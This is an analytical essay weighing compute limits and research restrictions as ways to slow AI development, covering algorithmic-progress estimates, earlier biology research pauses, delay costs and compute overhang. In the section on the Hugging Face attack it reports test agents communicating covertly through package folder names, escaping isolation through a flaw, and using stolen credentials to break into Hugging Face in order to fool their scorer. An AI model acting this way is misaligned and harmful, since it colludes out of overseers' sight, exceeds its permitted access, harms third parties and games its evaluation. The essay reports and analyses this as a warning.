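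Anthropic's AI system, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that this shows the technology is helpful, but not "a great leap". That is a reasonable reading of the code figures alone. Writing code is only one part of research, and people may become the bottleneck if they still have to choose the problems and judge the results.

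People can reasonably want more time without being sure that recursive self-improvement will happen. It might happen, and developers can't yet oversee the systems they already have.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gave the clearest evidence so far of that second problem. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to see what they could do. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

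On 8 July, agents that could not complete their tasks began leaving messages for one another in the folder names of a service from which they could all install software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group.

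OpenAI reports that the agents used an unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet. There they found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems, ran their own code on 41 of the processes that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the answers and could have cheated without the break-in, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

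OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and connected the two the next day. It had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents using the package service as a message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the company found that someone or something had taken control of the service. It made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

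The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and some of the agents' activity was missing from their data. They also relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, and they say the AI was often unreliable. But OpenAI's account matches theirs on the main events. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it could be the last.

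Slowing the growth of compute is less obviously the right response. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses in its products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. The company could use that monitoring in its tests and isolate its agents properly without delaying any training runs. The attack is good evidence that developers need time to fix such problems before they build more capable agents, but on its own it is stronger evidence for a delay of months than for one of years.

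### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei gives the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting slower progress; the other is recursive self-improvement. He argues that a more capable group of agents, with goals just as badly misaligned, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This assumes that capabilities keep rising quickly while developers make little progress on alignment, the work of getting AI to act on the values and goals people intend.

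He does not regret opposing a pause in 2023. He says it was unclear then what anyone would do with the extra time, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers now have models that behave in the ways they need to understand. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to improve alignment.

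This explains well why technical researchers could do more with a delay now than in 2023, but it is less convincing as a complete case against the earlier pause. The Future of Life Institute wanted to use those six months partly to write safety protocols and arrange outside audits, and officials did not need dangerous models to start on that. People could also have begun building the institutions Amodei calls for, with independent evaluators inside AI companies, three years earlier.

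Amodei wants to slow down without stopping, so that developers have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. He thinks society also needs more time to discuss how it will use the technology. Others in the industry want the option to slow down too: in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi counted 1,224 employees of leading AI companies who had signed a July letter asking for it.

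Lifland thinks a slowdown would have to last many years to make the risk very small, because he doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Neither he nor Amodei can point to an established timetable for solving the problem. A year of useful work would reduce the risk somewhat under either view, but if Lifland is right, a good deal of risk would remain when development sped up again.

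### Whether safety research needs newer models

The most serious objection to premise 2 is that safety researchers need the models a limit would prevent. Pachocki says that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and gives two examples. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This technique was key to building the early AI assistants. The second is monitoring a model's chain of thought, which became possible only when developers built models that reason in words.

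The second example is weaker than it looks. Monitoring the chain of thought lets developers watch the abilities that reasoning adds. If a compute limit had delayed reasoning models, it would have delayed both the monitoring method and the abilities that researchers needed to monitor. Pachocki now says that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

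Amodei replies that existing models already offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Under a limit on future training, researchers could still spend years studying why these models deceive people or cheat on tests, and trying to correct it. But the strict limit on post-training in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues could rule out large experiments in retraining a model to behave better. A limit designed to help safety research would need an exception for such experiments, and inspectors would then have to prevent companies from using the exception to make their models more capable.

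Researchers also cannot be sure that a method that works on today's models will work on tomorrow's. At some point they have to build a somewhat more capable model and check. This favours a growth limit over a permanent cap, because new models would still appear but researchers would have longer to study each one before the next.

Another version of the objection is about defence. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to protect computer systems and stop other AI from doing harm. Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. It is circular if everyone follows the same limit, since the attackers' models will also improve more slowly. But if some developers ignore the limit, those who obey it may fall behind on defence. So this version actually challenges premise 4.

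### What two earlier research pauses achieved

Biologists have twice paused a line of research while they worked out how to do it safely, so premise 2 can be tested against examples outside AI.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses, might escape and make people ill. Scientists appear to have kept to the request.

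About 140 researchers met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under new rules. The greater the estimated risk, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and some experiments required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with doing much to keep research from outpacing the understanding of its risks.

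The pause produced workable rules in about seven months, but little new evidence about the danger. That evidence came after research resumed. In the late 1970s, for example, scientists in a high-security laboratory exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus and found much less risk than many had feared. Regulators then relaxed the rules. So the moratorium probably didn't prevent a disaster, but it did give scientists a safe way to find out that their fears were exaggerated.

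The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer but resolved less. Gain-of-function experiments alter a virus in ways that may make it more infectious or deadly, usually to learn how a pandemic might arise. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10 of them.

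During the pause, consultants wrote a study of about a thousand pages on the risks and benefits, and a federal advisory board recommended extra review for the most dangerous experiments. In December 2017 the government adopted a review process along those lines and lifted the pause. By 2021 only three projects had gone through the review. Scientists still disagreed about which experiments were too risky, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy.

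Both pauses support a modest version of premise 2. People used the time, and each pause ended with new rules. But the biologists at Asilomar had advantages that AI developers lack. They were mostly academics who depended on a few public funders. Genentech, which built one of the first big businesses on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976. Homeland Security Newswire points out that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals may be capable of.

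The biologists also had a clearer task, because they already knew, for the most part, how to contain microbes in a laboratory and had to decide which precautions each experiment needed. AI developers can improve their containment too, as OpenAI has had to do since July. But Pachocki says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training. AI researchers would have to spend much of a slowdown looking for a solution to that problem.

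## Whether AI would keep improving under a compute limit

A limit on training compute gives researchers more time only if it slows AI progress. Developers can improve AI without larger training runs by finding more efficient training methods, preparing better data, or letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. The main technical objection to a limit is that such progress would continue and gradually cancel the limit's effect.

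### A simple model of the slowdown

Researchers combine compute and methods in a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

The algorithmic gain is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen since some base year. If the gain is 3, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the base year's methods. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because most estimates of the gain also include the effect of better data.

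Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If a limit held compute growth to twofold, effective compute would still grow sixfold. If a cap froze compute, effective compute would grow threefold.

It would be wrong to conclude that going from 15-fold to threefold growth removes four-fifths of the progress. Each time effective compute doubles, capability rises by roughly the same amount, so the fair comparison is between logarithms:

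slowdown = 1 − ln(yearly growth with the limit) ÷ ln(yearly growth without it)

For the freeze this gives 1 − ln 3 ÷ ln 15, or 59%. The table repeats the calculation for faster algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute growth, no limit | With compute growth limited to twofold | With compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 6× (34% slower) | 3× (59% slower) |
| 6× | 30× | 12× (27% slower) | 6× (47% slower) |
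| 10× | 50× | 20× (23% slower) | 10× (41% slower) |

A freeze would therefore slow AI progress by about half but not stop it. At the threefold rate, a hundredfold increase in effective compute takes 20 months with no limit, 31 months with the twofold limit and 50 months with a freeze. Any limit on compute has less effect when methods improve faster.

These figures rest on the assumption that training compute would otherwise keep growing fivefold a year, and it is unclear whether that trend has continued into 2026. If compute would otherwise have only tripled each year, the twofold limit would slow progress by 18% instead of 34%. They also rest on two assumptions that many researchers dispute: that a better method helps small and large training runs equally, and that researchers would keep finding better methods at the same rate however fast compute grows.

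### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and assumed that each parameter and each token of data became more effective by a constant percentage every year. They then fitted those percentages to records of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which compounds to a 22,000-fold gain over the period.

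The method wrongly treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower. The article's author, who worked on the 2024 paper, concedes that this could be a devastating rebuttal. The 2024 paper's estimate is also dated, because it covers only pre-training and stops before reasoning models appeared.

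Other figures are close to Ho's estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess by Amodei of about fourfold a year and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling prices of open models. But those prices reflect the cost of running models, while Ho's estimate concerns the cost of training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

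capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods and different amounts of compute. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

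The range around this figure is 1 to 50, mostly because k is very uncertain. The estimate of k uses three families of four models each. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain each year, while the Llama 3.1 family implies a 20-fold gain, and the researchers cannot explain the difference.

They also estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 units a year at the frontier. That slowdown of about 46% is very close to the 47% in the table above, but it does not independently confirm that figure, because they calculate the improvement in methods by subtracting the effect of compute from the overall trend. Their range for progress at fixed compute, 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, is perhaps more informative. A freeze would remove about four-fifths of progress at the low end of that range and about a tenth at the high end.

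The highest estimates measure a different quantity, the speed at which followers can catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the nonprofit whose staff wrote the draft treaty described earlier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls after some model has first reached it. Its author set a series of levels on an index of ten tests. For each level, he drew a line through the models that had each reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line showed a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average of all the lines showed a fall of nearly 60-fold. After considering other evidence, he estimates a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

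Two models from Alibaba are an example of this catching up. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model writes out much more reasoning before it answers, so it uses more compute when it runs, which offsets some of the apparent saving in training.

A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that its trend lines varied far too much for the method to be reliable. With only the models that had the best compute estimates, some lines showed a gain of 1.15-fold a year and others more than 19,000-fold. The critic added that developers tune newer models to do well on popular tests. He still agreed that catch-up is faster than threefold a year.

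Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on the answers of a model that already has the ability they want, while the leading developer has no such model to learn from. If a freeze held everyone at the same level of training compute, followers could use the best model to make copies of it with less compute, but they couldn't surpass it in the same way. The catch-up rate therefore overstates how fast the best models would improve under a freeze.

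The catch-up rate is the right one to use for a cap set well below the frontier, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that much compute. If the catch-up rate is 20-fold a year, developers could match Grok 4 within the cap after about two years. At sixfold a year it would take three and a half years, and at threefold nearly six. These estimates assume developers remain free to do research and learn from existing models, but the draft treaty restricts both.

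After reviewing these and other estimates, Epoch AI's article gives a guess that methods, including those for post-training, improve about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. It adds that this guess might change from day to day.

### Whether better methods need more compute

The most promising reply to the objection is that compute produces much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models, and replaced its components with older ones. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components made less than a twofold difference. At this small scale, all the improvements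 they tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about eight, compared with a pre-transformer model.

They then compared transformers of various sizes with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extending this trend to the training runs typical of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

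Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should divide extra compute equally between parameters and data, which gave another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. These two changes accounted for 88% (on a log scale) of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, which was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

A gain that grows with compute can look like a series of new inventions. Suppose researchers discovered the transformer and then found no further improvements, while developers kept training larger models. Their methods would seem to get better every year compared with an LSTM, because each larger run would benefit more from the same discovery. If compute stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too.

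This changes the worked figures greatly. Suppose that part of the threefold yearly gain appears only as training runs get larger, and that a limit reduces this part in proportion to the compute growth it prevents, measured on a log scale.

| Share of algorithmic progress that depends on growing compute | Slowdown with a twofold growth limit | Slowdown with a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 59% |
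| Half | 45% | 80% |
| 88% | 54% | 95% |

If methods improve sixfold a year, the three figures for a freeze become 47%, 74% and 94%. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that regulating compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The bottom row overstates what a freeze could do today. The largest model in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 spans a factor of more than 10,000. Much of the 88% comes from the move to transformers, and the next improvements may not depend on scale to the same degree. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and tests no improvements in data. Epoch AI also points out that models had recently become more capable without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation. The true effect is probably between the first two rows, which would still make a freeze more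 effective than the simple model suggests.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers need much more compute to find out which are worth using. Scher says nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

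A cap on individual training runs might even speed up this research, because companies could use the chips they had set aside for bigger models to run more experiments. Something similar happened in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra models. Other models took up about 85% of the computing capacity this freed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A limit on all the compute a company uses to improve its models would prevent such a shift, as long as auditors could tell experiments from ordinary use.

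Automated research could also speed up algorithmic progress. Economic models of this process measure the returns to research with a number, r. If r is 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles the efficiency of training, and if r is 2, it quadruples it. When r is above 1, AI systems that do research can improve themselves faster and faster without any more chips. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. A writer for Epoch AI argues that these estimates are biased down by assuming only threefold progress a year, and biased up by ignoring how much progress has come from bigger training runs. On balance, he thinks this acceleration is less likely than he used to, though still possible.

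Even a much milder acceleration would weaken a freeze. If automated research raised the yearly algorithmic gain from threefold to ninefold, effective compute would grow ninefold a year with no growth in training compute. On a log scale, that is 81% as fast as the 15-fold yearly growth people were used to. A freeze imposed at that point would still slow AI compared with having no limit, but people would notice only a slight change of pace.

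### Gains from post-training and inference

Most estimates of algorithmic progress barely cover post-training, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for it. This can make a limit on pre-training look more effective than it would be. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, cited by Epoch AI, estimated that the post-training used for early reasoning models improved results on mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

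If that tenfold gain had arrived within one year, on top of the usual threefold improvement in methods, effective compute would have grown 30-fold even with pre-training frozen. Without the freeze it would have grown 150-fold. The freeze would have slowed progress by only 32%, and AI would still have improved faster than in a normal year with no limit. Developers cannot count on a gain that large every year, and reasoning helps less on some other tasks.

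A cap on total training compute works better as post-training expands, because pre-training and post-training share the same allowance. Inference is harder to deal with because a cap on training doesn't cover it. A company can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and choose the best result. But the company pays for training once and for extra inference on every task, which makes extra inference too expensive for many everyday uses.

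That expense gives little protection against the most dangerous uses. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* mentions a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A criminal willing to pay many times that amount has no reason to be deterred if a model trained under a cap needs ten times as much inference.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that agreements might later have to cover post-training and inference. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes rules for both. When a company adjusts an existing model, he would count all the model's earlier training and the compute used to prepare the new data. For a model that learns from a larger one, he would add the larger model's training too. His speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would also apply to inference. That might restrain a company running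 a vast number of AI researchers at once, but it would still let one model reason about one problem for a very long time.

### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), the best-known case against relying on compute, predates most of these developments. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the language model developer Cohere, examined whether bigger models are always better and whether a model becomes riskier at some particular amount of compute. She concluded that thresholds as governments were using them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

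Hooker also observed that no model then in use met the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American executive order on AI. She took this as a sign that the government cared more about imagined future models than about harm from existing ones. This part of her critique is out of date. Grok 4 was trained with about five times the threshold amount of compute, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

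Defenders of thresholds have answered some of her other points by proposing a more limited role for thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat compute as a first filter, much as the Institute for Law & AI does. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, even though small models sometimes beat larger ones. GPT-5 has since weakened that argument, but a filter can still work despite a few such exceptions if officials can also select models for examination in other ways.

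Her point about predicting abilities still holds, since even Pachocki does not know which abilities the next drop in perplexity will bring. The changing relationship between compute and capability is an even bigger problem for a fixed cap than for a filter. Tests can supplement a filter that misses a model, but under a fixed cap developers can still build more capable models every year.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers that draws on Hooker's essay, suggests clearer rules for counting operations and thresholds that change over time. Aguirre and the drafters of the treaty have since written detailed counting rules. People disagree more about whether thresholds should rise or fall. As more companies train large models, officials who want to focus on a few leading developers have a reason to raise thresholds, while anyone who wants to hold capability down has to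 lower them.

### Lowering the cap or restricting research

To keep the best model under a cap at about the same level, a regulator would have to divide the cap each year by that year's algorithmic gain. A cap that started at 10²⁷ FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three years if the annual gain were threefold, and to 4.6 × 10²⁴ if it were sixfold. If the regulator assumed a threefold gain and the true gain was sixfold, the effective compute allowed under the cap would grow eightfold over those three years. Since published estimates of the gain differ by much more than these two rates do, a regulator would do better to adjust the cap each year after testing what new models near the cap can do.

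Scher and colleagues would let the parties to their proposed treaty change its thresholds after it takes effect. The initial thresholds are low partly because developers can already do a lot with modest amounts of compute. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that was near the frontier in 2025, took only about four times as much compute as the proposed cap allows.

Lowering a cap makes it much harder to enforce. Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in a year takes about 32,000 H100s running at full speed, while 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 150. Inspectors would have to look for far smaller clusters and deal with many more organisations, including some that had never tried to build a frontier model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that even fixed thresholds could strain governments, because it forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

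Governments could also slow the improvement of methods directly. Scher argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as compute, and the draft treaty he wrote with colleagues would do both. It would ban research that makes frontier models more capable or helps people evade the treaty, such as by training a model across many scattered computers. Governments could permit some related work under supervision. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute significantly to frontier research, and guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level.

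If progress fell in line with effort, cutting research effort by 90% would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 1.12-fold. Together with a freeze on compute, that would slow AI by 96%. Progress might fall by less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas, or by more, because they would have to work in secret and do without large experiments. Both figures are speculative, but they help explain why people who want to stop AI, rather than just slow it, are drawn to restricting research.

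Such a ban would burden people who may never have trained a large model. Scher's list of ways to enforce it includes reviewing papers before publication, monitoring researchers' work computers and searching their homes or offices with a warrant. He thinks penalties could include prison. Scientists would face limits on what they could investigate and publish in a field where the same result often makes models both safer and more capable. A researcher unsure whether an experiment was legal might well abandon it, even if it would have helped with safety.

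Such rules would also miss a lot of the work that improves AI. If half of important innovations need fewer than eight H100s, governments can't find all the research by looking for chips, and Scher says he knows of no reliable way to detect clusters that small. Work on better data is also hard to identify, because a company that pays doctors or programmers to write examples is not obviously doing AI research. Restricting this would mean regulating a lot of ordinary paid work. And if AI systems come to do most of the research, a ban on what people may study will matter less. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but the systems are easy to copy, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware.

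## The costs of a limit and the jump when it ends

A slowdown would make people wait longer for whatever benefits better AI would bring. The delay might also be shorter than intended, because chips pile up while a limit is in force and developers can use them all when it ends.

### The benefits people would wait for

John Villasenor, who studies technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, objected to the 2023 open letter partly because he thought a moratorium would delay AI's benefits. He argued that AI would clearly help with drug development, medical diagnosis and weather forecasting, and would bring other benefits nobody could foresee. He worried most about delays in education and in access to legal services.

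Amodei wants to slow AI development even though he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The usual reply is that a limit on training leaves existing models in use. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, notes that if companies stopped building more powerful models, people could still use today's chatbots and find new uses for them. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* adds that if more powerful AI comes later, models at today's level have time to spread through the economy. This answers much of Villasenor's list, since teachers and lawyers are still learning what current models can do. It answers Amodei less well, because the cures he describes may need better models. But new treatments also have to go through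 long clinical trials, and if those are the bottleneck, a year's delay in AI would delay cures by less than a year.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives the most optimistic version of the reply. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's economic model projects that world output would still grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, even with severe limits on AI and robots. The projection depends on the group's belief that AI well short of superintelligence will transform the economy. Someone who doubts that will also doubt that a delay would sacrifice so little growth.

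### Two attempts to price the delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs the deaths that would occur during a delay against the danger of going ahead. He counts only people alive today and assumes they have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never, launching it would raise average life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would be 33%.

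Few supporters of a compute limit want to wait forever, so Bostrom's model of timing is more relevant. It assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a constant percentage each year:

best delay in years = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk from launching today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400). The speed of safety progress is r, which equals −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

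| Risk if launched today | Best delay if risk falls 10% a year | Best delay if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0.6 years |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

These results support a limit more than the 97% figure suggests. If the risk today is 20%, a two-year delay only has to lower it to about 16% for the benefits to match the costs. Amodei thinks a year or two of work could "greatly reduce" the risk, which would be more than enough.

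The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. In it, people die at a steady 2.5% a year, but most people with 40 years left won't die in the next two. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the two-year delay breaks even if the risk falls from 20% to about 19%.

Leaving out future generations matters even more, because extinction would also prevent their lives. Bostrom showed in 2003 that counting those lives can justify very long delays. In a note on the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the paper leaves out other important factors too.

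He does object to slowing down now, because he expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the dangerous system itself to study. He would get to that point quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying the system widely. But he admits that fierce competition leaves less room for such a pause, and today's competitors are only months apart. People who expect no developer to pause at that point have a reason to favor slowing down earlier.

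In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) measures the value of AI services lost by slowing development. His model starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. In his model, this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of losing control of AI. Of the plans he finds that meet a set safety standard, the one that loses the least value has a company use all its compute for safety research for seven and a half months, then develop AI at the original pace with 40% of its compute still going to safety. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years but only 4.1% over five, and the risk falls to 8%.

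Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project and fitted the productivity of safety research to another of the group's guesses. If the regulator has to allow for research being only about 70% as productive as assumed, a plan that still meets the standard gives up 13% of services over five years. The delay therefore seems to sacrifice little if safety research works roughly as well as its supporters hope, but nobody has measured whether it does.

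### How hardware piles up

A limit on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips to serve customers. When it ends, they can move those chips to training. People call this backlog a compute overhang, and its size follows from two growth rates:

backlog = (yearly hardware growth ÷ yearly growth the limit allows)ʸᵉᵃʳˢ

Suppose the hardware available for a single training run grows 2.5-fold a year. After a three-year freeze, developers could train with 2.5³, or about 15.6, times as much compute as before. If a limit had instead let training compute double each year over those three years, the increase when it ended would be (2.5 ÷ 2)³, or about 1.95-fold.

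| Hardware growth per year | Backlog after a three-year freeze | Backlog after three years of a twofold growth limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.4× | none |
| 2.5× | 15.6× | 1.95× |
| 4× | 64× | 8× |

The last row uses Gan's assumption that a company's compute doubles every six months. In the middle row, a freeze at the level of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) could end with a training run of 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the fivefold yearly growth seen since 2020, that increase would take about 20 months. The backlog from the twofold limit equals about five months of growth at that rate.

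These are upper limits, because a company that used all its chips for training would have none left to serve paying customers. The first big run would also take time. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

When a limit ends, the overhang by itself lets developers catch up to where they would have been without the limit, but not get ahead of it. They can skip the models in between, so the world loses the chance to learn from those weaker systems. A ban on all frontier training makes the jump bigger because better methods also go unused during the ban, whereas under a cap developers use most new methods as they find them. If methods improve threefold a year, a three-year ban multiplies the 15.6-fold jump by 27, to about 420-fold in effective compute.

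### Whether catching up is dangerous

The overhang also reduces the delay a pause achieves. Gan models a company that stops for 12 months at the start of his 18-month period while its compute keeps growing fourfold a year. His equations imply that it completes the period's progress only about five months later than it would have without the pause.

In his model, this pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if people learn nothing from it. The company waits with a fairly harmless AI system, then passes quickly through the later stages, so the world spends fewer months exposed to the most dangerous systems. If the pause begins after month 12.8, the risk rises because the company spends the year with a much more dangerous system in use.

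Gan's result assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how much stronger it is, not on how quickly developers get there. People worried about overhang reject that assumption. Gan acknowledges that faster progress could be disproportionately dangerous, and notes that the AI Futures Project has warned of a very fast takeoff after an international agreement ends. If evaluators need several months with each new generation, as Amodei argues, a company that skips a generation or builds two in quick succession gives them too little time. Amodei's account seems to describe current testing better than Gan's assumption does, so the overhang is a real problem even if Gan's arithmetic is right.

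### Keeping the jump small

Hardware investment might fall during a freeze, since a company that can't train bigger models has less reason to buy chips. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, the backlog after three years would be only 3.4-fold. But the AI Futures Project wants companies to use the freed compute to serve customers so that they keep earning revenue, which could pay for more chips. Strong demand for existing models would reduce the losses during a freeze but leave a large backlog. If demand is weak, the backlog shrinks, but so do the benefits expected from existing models during the freeze. Gan's models can't show which is more likely, because they assume compute grows at the same rate whatever the company does.

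Governments could also lift the limit in steps. If the ceiling rose fivefold a year after a three-year freeze, the pace before the freeze, while hardware still grew 2.5-fold, the ceiling would take about four years to catch up with the hardware (ln 15.6 ÷ ln 2). Enforcement would therefore last about seven years in total. After three years of the twofold growth limit, the same exit would take about one year. This is a strong reason for anyone worried about overhang to prefer a growth limit over a freeze.

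A gradual exit also frees chips for safety work. In Gan's scenario, a company that starts a year late can keep its original pace of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

Another way to prevent a backlog is to limit the production of chips. An ordinary production limit would leave fewer chips for everyone, including people using existing models. To avoid this, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed in October 2026 that for about ten years factories make "inference-only" chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Inference-only chips run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. The stock of training hardware would stop growing, while more computing power would become available to run existing models. When the pause ended, companies would still have the data centres and factories,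 but the jump would be slower because they would need time to make and install new training chips.

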